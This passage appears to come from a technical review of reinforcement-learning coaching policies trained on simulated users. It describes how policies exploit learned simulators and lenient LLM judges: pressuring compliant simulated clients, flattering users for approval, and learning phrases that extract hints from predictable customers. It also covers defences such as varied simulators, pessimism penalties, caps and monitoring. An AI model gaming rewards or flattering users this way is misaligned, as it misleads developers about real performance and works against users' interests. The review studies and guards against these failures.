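A policy can also exploit language-model clients that agree whatever the coach does. The profile-only clients in Zhu and colleagues' smoking simulations nearly always committed to a next step, even after a confrontational conversation. Suppose a commitment is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.95 per turn. If pressure works on 89 per cent of clients in 5 turns and careful counselling works on all of them in 15, pressure is worth 0.69 and careful counselling 0.46. A policy trained on these clients would learn to use pressure, even though it succeeds less often.

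When a coaching policy is rewarded for the client's approval, flattery increases its reward. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes how simulated users who agree with a chatbot's errors can lead it to optimize for their approval instead of real success at the task. A coaching policy might learn to praise a client's plan instead of pointing out that she has abandoned it twice before.

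*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 451 people with 31 language-model simulators that brought the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same chatbot. The chatbot succeeded on 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and on up to 77.8 per cent with a simulator. The simulators volunteered more information and were less likely to complain when something went wrong. With four models that developers had specially trained to imitate users, the chatbot succeeded less often than it did with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following instructions rather than to greater realism.

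GPT-5.1 also rated conversations more favourably than the participants did. Its overall score for the same conversations was higher by 18 per cent of the scale. A policy could exploit this leniency if some replies, such as compliments, were overrated more than others. If every reply were overrated equally, the error would cancel out when replies were compared. The study did not train a chatbot on these ratings, so it does not show whether a policy would exploit the error.

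### Exploitation in games and robots

This problem is known as *model exploitation* in model-based reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns a simulator from data and then trains a policy inside it. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a neural network's imitation of a video game. The agent found ways of moving that kept the imitation's monsters from firing at all. It survived for about 2,090 time steps in the most predictable version of the imitation but only about 190 in the real game, no longer than an agent that moved at random.

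A simulator can predict more accurately and still produce worse policies. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examined a neural network that predicts how a four-legged robot will move. Such a network may be very accurate one time step ahead, but a policy trains on 100 consecutive steps, each starting from the previous prediction. Singh made 18 copies of the published network, trained each a little further on new data, and then trained walking policies inside them. All 18 copies predicted the robot's state more accurately than the original, both one and eight time steps ahead. The original network had produced policies that could walk, but 13 of the copies produced policies that failed when Singh tested them in a separate physics program.

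Singh trained other simulators from scratch on the published recording of the robot, which contains 200 seconds of walking and no falls. All of them produced policies that fell or stood still. A policy trained in such a simulator learns little about which movements would topple the robot, much as a coaching policy learns little about which messages make users leave if its simulator was fitted only to people who completed a programme. The comparison is limited because Singh tested one robot with one gait and used no hardware. The result still shows that low prediction error, which coaching teams also use to check their simulators, can be a poor guide to whether a policy will work.

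### Chatbots trained on simulated users

Experiments with chatbots are closer to coaching because the simulator plays a person. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes an experiment that tracks exploitation as training continues. The researchers trained a customer-service chatbot with customers simulated by the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. They ran two versions, one with a low temperature setting that made the customers' wording highly predictable and one in which the wording varied more. They then tested the chatbot at different stages of training with customers simulated by a second language model, GPT-4.1.

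The chatbot trained on predictable customers earned higher training rewards and reached them sooner. Its score on retail tasks with GPT-4.1 customers rose until around step 600 or 700 and then fell sharply, although it kept performing well with DeepSeek customers. The chatbot trained on more varied customers earned lower rewards during training, but its score with GPT-4.1 customers held up and eventually passed the first chatbot's.

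The researchers suspect that the chatbot learned phrases that drew extra hints from the predictable customers. They do not show these phrases, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated. The reward depended on whether the chatbot had made the right changes to a database, so the chatbot could not raise it just by pleasing a judge. For a coaching team, this implies that an objective outcome, such as a step count, does not prevent exploitation if the simulator also generates the behaviour that produces the outcome.

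*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* adds the most important test, one with people. Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small language model as assistants, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages people wrote to chatbots. Two other language models scored each conversation, and the assistants learned to increase that score. In the table, scores run from 0 to 100 and are comparable only within a row.

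| Test partner | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-playing user | Trained with the user based on real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| User based on real messages | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| A second user based on other real messages | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| People: comparisons won against the untrained assistant | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with the role-playing user gained 20 points when tested with that simulated user and about 12 with the simulators based on real messages, but it had no measurable gain with people. In the test with people, 283 participants each compared two assistants over at least five turns while writing something such as a blog post. They preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one about half the time, with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

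The 12 points matter because a test on a more realistic simulator would have made the training look successful. One possible reason is that the same language models scored the conversations in training and in these tests, so the assistant may have learned to produce what they score highly. Changing the simulated user does not expose errors in the scoring. But scores and preferences are different measures, and a modest real improvement might not have shown up in a choice between two texts.

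The mismatch also grew as conversations got longer. Suh and colleagues compared two assistants, one trained with a slightly more realistic role-player that opened with a real person's first message, and the other trained with the simulated user based on real messages. When both talked to the simulated user based on real messages, the assistant trained with the role-player fell further behind with each turn. These conversations had no more than five turns. A coaching programme lasts for months, so a small error in how simulated users respond has much more time to accumulate.

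People did not prefer the untrained assistant either, so the gain from training failed to transfer, but the experiment did not show that training made the assistant worse. The writing task may have limited any harm because participants could continue from the text they preferred, whereas a coached user does not have a second coach to choose from at every turn.

### A drop in performance without exploitation

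A policy can do worse with new users for reasons other than exploitation. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, trained chatbots with simulated customers who answer every question clearly. They then hid each sentence of the customer's replies from the chatbot with 40 per cent probability, without changing what the customer knew or wanted. The table shows the share of tasks that the larger of their two models completed.

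| | Chatbot receives every sentence | 40% of sentences hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, before training | 46.7% | 32.0% |
| Retail, after training | 53.9% | 41.2% |
| Bookings, before training | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Bookings, after training | 85.5% | 74.6% |

When users' replies were missing sentences, the trained chatbot's success rate fell by 12.7 percentage points in retail and 10.9 in bookings. The untrained chatbot's rate fell by 14.7 and 8.3 points, so the drop came mainly from the task becoming harder, not from training on ideal users. With incomplete replies, the trained chatbot still did better than the untrained one, by 9.2 points in retail and 5.6 in bookings, so some of what it learned from ideal users carried over.

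Training with incomplete replies did not reliably help. With standard reinforcement learning, chatbots trained with incomplete replies at a 40 per cent rate completed 39.2 per cent of retail tasks and 74.8 per cent of bookings under the same conditions, about the same as those trained on complete replies. A coaching team that sees a policy do worse in a second simulator should therefore compare it with an untrained or fixed policy in both simulators. If the policy's advantage over that baseline stays about the same, the second simulator is merely harder, but if the advantage vanishes or reverses, exploitation is a likely explanation.

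### Demonstrated and inferred harm

These experiments show that policies can exploit learned simulators and that gains with simulated users may not carry over to people, but none of them followed users of a coaching programme. The harms described for coaching, such as lost motivation, excessive messages and neglected patients, are inferences from equations and from how language-model clients behave. Excessive messaging is a realistic concern because field data show that responses to walking suggestions decline. The concern that a policy would drive users away to avoid negative rewards so far rests only on how someone might write the reward function.

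The Oralytics and MiWaves trials offer little chance to see such harm, because their teams used simulators to choose an algorithm, not to train a finished policy. A flaw in the simulator could still affect users through the choice of algorithm or the size of a penalty, but that effect would be hard to trace, especially in Oralytics, which had no group without coaching.

To attribute harm to a simulator, researchers would need to compare people coached by the trained policy with people who had no coaching or a simple fixed schedule, and to keep measuring after the coaching ends. They could then add the suspected missing effect to the simulator and check whether the revised simulator reproduces the harm and whether training in it produces a different policy.

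Even if gains in simulated reward transferred perfectly to real users, they would not show that those users benefit. *MIMESIS* (2026) tests trained chatbots on a panel of nine simulated users but reports no test with people, and it notes that simulators from different developers may share the same biases. Its measures also leave out users' autonomy, trust and long-term welfare. In persuasion tasks, a chatbot can achieve its assigned goal against the user's interests. For example, a coach that gets a tired patient to walk every day may be acting against the patient's interests, but a simulator that counts only steps would record a success.

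## Ways to limit exploitation before and during deployment

The simplest protection against exploitation is to train the policy on many different user models, so that it gains little from an error that only one of them contains. At the start of each simulated run, the program draws a new kind of user, for example one who tires of messages quickly or one whose motivation drops when rewarded. Robotics researchers call this *domain randomization*. Exploiting an error in only one of 20 equally likely models adds a twentieth of the gain to the average reward. If the policy receives the user's history, it can also learn to tell the kinds of user apart and treat them differently.

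The customer-service chatbot that held up better with a second simulator after training on more varied customers offers some support for this.

The models have to differ in structure as well as in parameters, though. A common way to get many models is to refit the same equations to random subsets of the data, which produces an *ensemble*. The models in an ensemble give different predictions where data are scarce, but they all omit whatever the equations omit. Twenty models without an overjustification effect will all favour daily rewards. The sensitivity variants for MiWaves differed in structure only to a small extent.

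### Choosing the best worst case

A team can score each policy by its worst result across the models instead of its average. Daily rewards might, for instance, erode unprompted activity in one model, as in the 60-day example, but not in the other.

| Policy | Active minutes with erosion | Active minutes without erosion | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily rewards | 491 | 900 | 491 |
| No rewards | 600 | 600 | 600 |

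Under the worst-case rule, the coach offers no rewards, however unlikely erosion is. If there is no erosion, the user does 300 fewer minutes of activity than they would have with rewards.

Other rules lead to the opposite choice. If the team maximizes the average, it would choose daily rewards as long as the probability of erosion is below about 73 per cent. If it minimizes the largest possible *regret*, it would also choose daily rewards, because they fall short of the better policy by at most 109 minutes, while offering no rewards can fall short by 300. The choice therefore depends both on the models and on how much potential benefit the team will give up to avoid harm.

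The worst-case rule is also sensitive to extreme models. One model in which any message makes users delete the app is enough to rule out coaching. The team therefore needs a reason to consider each model plausible, but it rarely has the data to exclude models of slow effects such as erosion.

### Penalizing actions outside the data

*Pessimistic* offline reinforcement learning lowers the simulated reward of actions that the source data cover poorly:

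penalized reward = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a).

Here r is the predicted reward, u is the uncertainty of the prediction, and λ is the strength of the penalty. MOPO, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues published in 2020 and tested mainly on simulated robots, estimates u with an ensemble of learned simulators.

Suppose a simulator predicts 200 extra steps a day from three suggestions, with an uncertainty of 20, and 300 from five suggestions, with an uncertainty of 150 because hardly anyone received that many. With λ = 1, the scores are 180 and 150, so the policy chooses three suggestions. ROGUE-UCB instead adds a bonus for uncertainty. That makes sense when an algorithm learns from real users, because trying an uncertain action shows whether it works, but trying it in a simulator only reproduces the simulator's prediction.

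A pessimism penalty would have prevented the policy from sending a suggestion at every one of the 210 decision points in a simulator fitted to the first HeartSteps trial. But that trial also contains almost no long breaks, so the penalty would discourage a week without suggestions just as much. The policy would stay close to the trial's rate of suggestions, even if users would recover from habituation with more rest.

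The penalty also misses harm from familiar actions. If participants in the source trial received rewards every day, the simulator has little uncertainty about daily rewards, so the penalty is small. The penalty does not reflect uncertainty about what happens after the trial unless some of the models include it.

### Testing on someone else's simulator

A policy that exploits an error in one simulator should lose its advantage in a simulator without that error. A team can therefore reserve one simulator for the final test, ideally one that other researchers built from different data. The test takes little work if such a simulator exists, but passing it is weak evidence. In the writing experiment by Suh and colleagues, an assistant that people did not prefer would have passed. Two coaching simulators can also easily omit the same effects, because few trials have measured recovery or motivation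 after coaching.

### A price for each prompt

A team can also change what the policy maximizes. For Oralytics, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, subtract a cost for burden from the brushing score. The algorithm learns from

R = Q − C,

where Q is the brushing score in seconds, up to 180. The cost C is zero if the app stays silent. If it sends a prompt, C has two parts:

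- ξ₁, if the person has been brushing well (an average above 111 seconds) and has recently received prompts at more than about 50 per cent of decision points.
- ξ₂, if the person has received prompts at more than about 80 per cent of decision points, however well she brushes.

Both averages cover the last 14 decision points, or one week, and give more weight to recent ones. The threshold is lower for good brushers because the designers believed that unnecessary prompts annoy people sooner. Like the penalties in BOTS, the cost stands in for later harm that a bandit would otherwise ignore. The designers still judged each algorithm only by brushing.

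To choose the costs ξ₁ and ξ₂, they simulated trials in which too many prompts cut a user's response to later prompts to 80 per cent, 50 per cent or none of its original level. The response recovered if the user had received fewer prompts by the next weekly check. In all three versions, setting both costs to zero gave the worst result for the average user and at the 25th percentile.

The simulated users lose responsiveness under exactly the conditions that trigger the penalty, with the same thresholds of 111 seconds, 50 per cent and 80 per cent. The simulations therefore show only that a penalty helps when the designers know what causes habituation.

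The penalty also fades quickly when prompts stop. If someone has received a prompt at every decision point for a week, one day without prompts brings her below the 80 per cent threshold, and three days bring her below the 50 per cent threshold. An algorithm could send a prompt every morning and none in the evening for all 70 days without penalty, because the weighted average is always about 48 per cent when the next morning prompt is due. The penalty limits bursts of prompts, but it wouldn't discourage a steady schedule that slowly wears people out.

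### Counting what remains after coaching

ADAPT uses feelings about exercise as the outcome, so extra steps that leave those feelings unchanged do not increase its algorithm's reward. However, this choice makes the reward sparser and noisier.

A team with a simulator can also extend each run beyond the end of coaching and count the activity in that period. In the reward example, suppose the simulator adds 60 days without rewards, and lost activity does not return. Over the full 120 days, daily rewards now produce about 519 minutes with erosion and 1,500 without it, compared with 1,200 for no rewards in either case. Maximizing the average now favours daily rewards only if the probability of erosion is below about 31 per cent, instead of 73 per cent, and minimizing regret favours no rewards.

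A withdrawal period also stops a policy from saving its rewards for the last days of the run, as the best policy did in the correct 60-day simulator. A reward on the final day adds 5 minutes but subtracts half a minute from every later day, so it isn't worthwhile if the withdrawal period is longer than ten days. The period would have to be longer if motivation gradually returned.

Adding a withdrawal period to a simulator is easy, but its value depends on the equations for what happens after coaching. If the simulator leaves out erosion, daily rewards will look harmless however long the withdrawal period is.

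### Improving a policy from logged data

Some teams can avoid simulated psychology by learning from the records of an earlier programme. *Policy Optimization for Personalized Interventions in Behavioral Health* (Baek, Boutilier and colleagues, 2023) does this for Keheala, a service in Kenya that supports tuberculosis patients through months of medication. Patients confirm by phone each day that they have taken their medicine, and they become eligible for a call after two days without a confirmation. On an average day, 210 patients were eligible and staff called about 26 of them, in close to random order.

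Their method, DecompPI, has three steps:

1. For each patient and day, it records the patient's state, whether she received a call, and how often she confirmed during the rest of her treatment.
2. It fits one model of later confirmations after a call and another for days without one. The difference between their predictions is the value of calling that patient now.
3. Each day, staff call the patients with the highest positive values, up to the number of calls they can make.

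Because the outcome is measured through the end of treatment, it includes delayed benefit and delayed fatigue without a separate equation for either. Patients who had already received many calls had lower values, which Baek and colleagues attribute to fatigue. Another possible explanation is that patients who respond poorly to calls tend to receive more of them.

The method limits exploitation by improving the old policy only once. Its values assume that the old policy will continue after today's decision, as it did in the records. A second round would require estimating the new policy's long-run value, but few patients received the sequence of actions it would choose. If an app sends prompts at random half the time, a given sequence of ten decisions occurs once in 1,024 tries, and a given sequence of 60, or two a day for a month, occurs about once in a billion billion.

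Baek and colleagues prove that the method does at least as well as a policy that calls people at random, if the values are correct and the budget is at least as large. They also give an example where it does worse than another kind of starting policy. In a simplified model with two states, confirming and not confirming, and with few calls to go round, it achieves at least about half of the improvement that the best policy could. There, the value of a call is approximately

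τ / (p + g),

where τ is the increase in the chance that the patient resumes tomorrow, p is her chance of resuming without a call and g is the chance that she later stops again. Suppose a call raises one patient's chance from 10 to 20 per cent and another's from 35 to 48 per cent, and g is 10 per cent for both. A bandit calls the second patient, because the immediate gain is larger. The formula gives 0.5 additional days of confirmation for the first and about 0.3 for the second, who would probably have resumed soon anyway.

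The team still needed a simulator to test DecompPI, and fitted it to different patients from those who supplied the policy's data. Simulated patients confirmed on 62.0 per cent of days with the usual 26 calls a day, 62.2 per cent with DecompPI's 12 calls, and 54.2 per cent with no calls.

The team also tested the simulator under a change of policy, a demanding test that few coaching simulators have faced. They fitted the model to the first half of the trial, which had about 46 calls a day, and used it to predict the second half, which had about 21. The predicted chances were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points without a call and 3.1 points after one. These results are promising, but the test was not a field trial, and the second error is large compared with the effect of a call, which is about 9 points in the simulator for the patients the usual policy selects.

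The approach needs thousands of patients and nearly random decisions, and it can't evaluate actions nobody took. Baek and colleagues therefore barred every policy from calling patients who had missed fewer than two days. They also excluded patients with missing information or too little data, which reduced the sample from 5,433 to 3,594 and may have removed people who gave up early.

### Offline evaluation of coaching conversations

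Logged data can also help a team compare rules for a language-model coach without trying each rule on users. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) examines a coach that can search the web, analyse the user's health data with code or send emails. Seven students used it and rated 280 of its replies.

The evaluation weights each logged reply by its probability under the new rule divided by its probability under the old one. If the coach used a tool in a quarter of similar situations, each reply with a tool counts four times towards the estimate for "always use a tool", and replies without one don't count. The coach had not randomized these choices, so Ozolcer and Bae had to estimate the old probabilities. For tool use, the estimates were off by about 16 percentage points on average, which makes the weights unreliable.

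Always using a tool had the highest combined score, 0.30 (95 per cent interval 0.00 to 0.52), compared with 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.20) for never using one. The intervals overlap considerably, and the ranking also depends on how the combined score weights its parts. Never using a tool did slightly better on user satisfaction and on an unweighted score for tool success and engagement.

Ozolcer and Bae emphasize that heavy tool use seemed to harm users with low health literacy and high confidence, even though it raised the average. This is a good reason to report results by subgroup, but seven people in four groups average fewer than two per group, so the apparent harm may come from a single student. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because they come from resampling 23 sessions rather than people.

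A sample this small can show that the method runs on real logs and expose faults such as web searches that return no link. It can suggest that a rule affects some users differently from others, but cannot establish which kinds of user are at risk. Ozolcer and Bae evaluate each reply separately and make no claim about long-term value, so their method would not detect a coach that pleases users at first but makes them dependent over several months.

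### Safeguards during deployment

After deployment, the most dependable limit is a hard cap, because it works even if every simulation was wrong. If the cap allows at most one reward in any ten days, the user in the erosion example loses no more than about 64 of her 600 minutes, even if the rewards fall on the worst days. If rewards cause no erosion, the same cap limits her total to 630 minutes instead of 900.

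Limiting the probability of sending a prompt keeps the effects of prompts measurable, but it also sets a minimum for the average number of prompts each person receives. Trella and colleagues report that the final design of the Oralytics algorithm sends each prompt with a probability between 20 and 80 per cent. Over 140 decisions, each person receives between 28 and 112 prompts on average, so even someone who would be better off without prompts gets about 28. Li and colleagues suggest tailoring the limits to put either safety or learning first when messages differ in burden or risk.

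Apps can let users protect themselves by turning suggestions off. According to Liu and colleagues, participants in ADAPT will be able to do this for a while, during which the algorithm cannot send any. This protects people who notice that they are annoyed and change the setting.

Fallback rules cover technical failures and lost contact. When an Oralytics participant stops opening the app, the schedule on her phone uses her last known brushing average for two weeks, then sends prompts at random half the time. This keeps some coaching going, but it is questionable because it may burden her with more prompts than the algorithm would choose, since the algorithm sends a prompt only 30 per cent of the time when it expects no effect. Staff also text participants who have not opened the app for five days and call them five days later. The calls probably help, but they make dropout in the trial a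 poor guide to dropout without staff follow-up.

The team also planned to monitor the running algorithm automatically, as *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes. This suits sudden failures, such as a server outage or a burst of prompts, because they show up in the system's records within hours or days.

Staged trials limit how many people a failure can reach. Oralytics ran a small pilot in spring 2023, then enrolled about five people every two weeks in the main trial. Until the 15th participant had started, the algorithm chose prompts using only its initial estimates. Gradual enrollment works well against a fault that appears in the first week. But about 25 people have enrolled by the time the first participants finish their 70 days, so a harm that appears only after coaching ends would have gone unnoticed in all of them.

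### Detecting slow harm

Most of these safeguards would miss the erosion of motivation. In the reward example, the user is active for 10.1 minutes on day 14 of daily rewards, almost the same as before the programme. A monitoring system would detect nothing unusual, although she would now manage only 4.9 minutes without a reward.

Randomizing whether each reward is given does not reveal the problem either. Users would always be active for 5 minutes more on days with a reward than on comparable days without one, even as their total activity fell, because erosion lowers activity equally on both kinds of day.

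To detect slow harm, the team needs a withdrawal test like the one for undermining, comparing a randomly chosen group whose rewards stop with another that never received any. If rewards stop after two weeks in the example, the groups' activity would differ by about 5 minutes a day. If people's average activity during a week's pause has a standard deviation of 10 minutes, about 60 people per group would be enough to detect that difference reliably. The drawback is that some people lose coaching that may have been helping them.

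The monitoring plan should also track dropout and users' feelings about the activity, but these need a comparison group because both can worsen without coaching. If prompts raise the daily hazard of dropping out from 1 to 1.5 per cent, a 90-day trial needs about 155 people per group to detect the increase, more than twice the entire Oralytics sample.

This makes stopping rules difficult to set. In a small trial, a rule that pauses coaching only after a statistically significant increase in dropout would rarely act in time. Checking more often increases the risk of false alarms. With ten checks of the accumulating data at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19 per cent. Since a short pause in coaching usually does little damage, a team can reasonably accept more false alarms for pausing than for ending the trial. It should set both thresholds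 before the first participant enrols, so that a wish to defend its results doesn't influence the choice.
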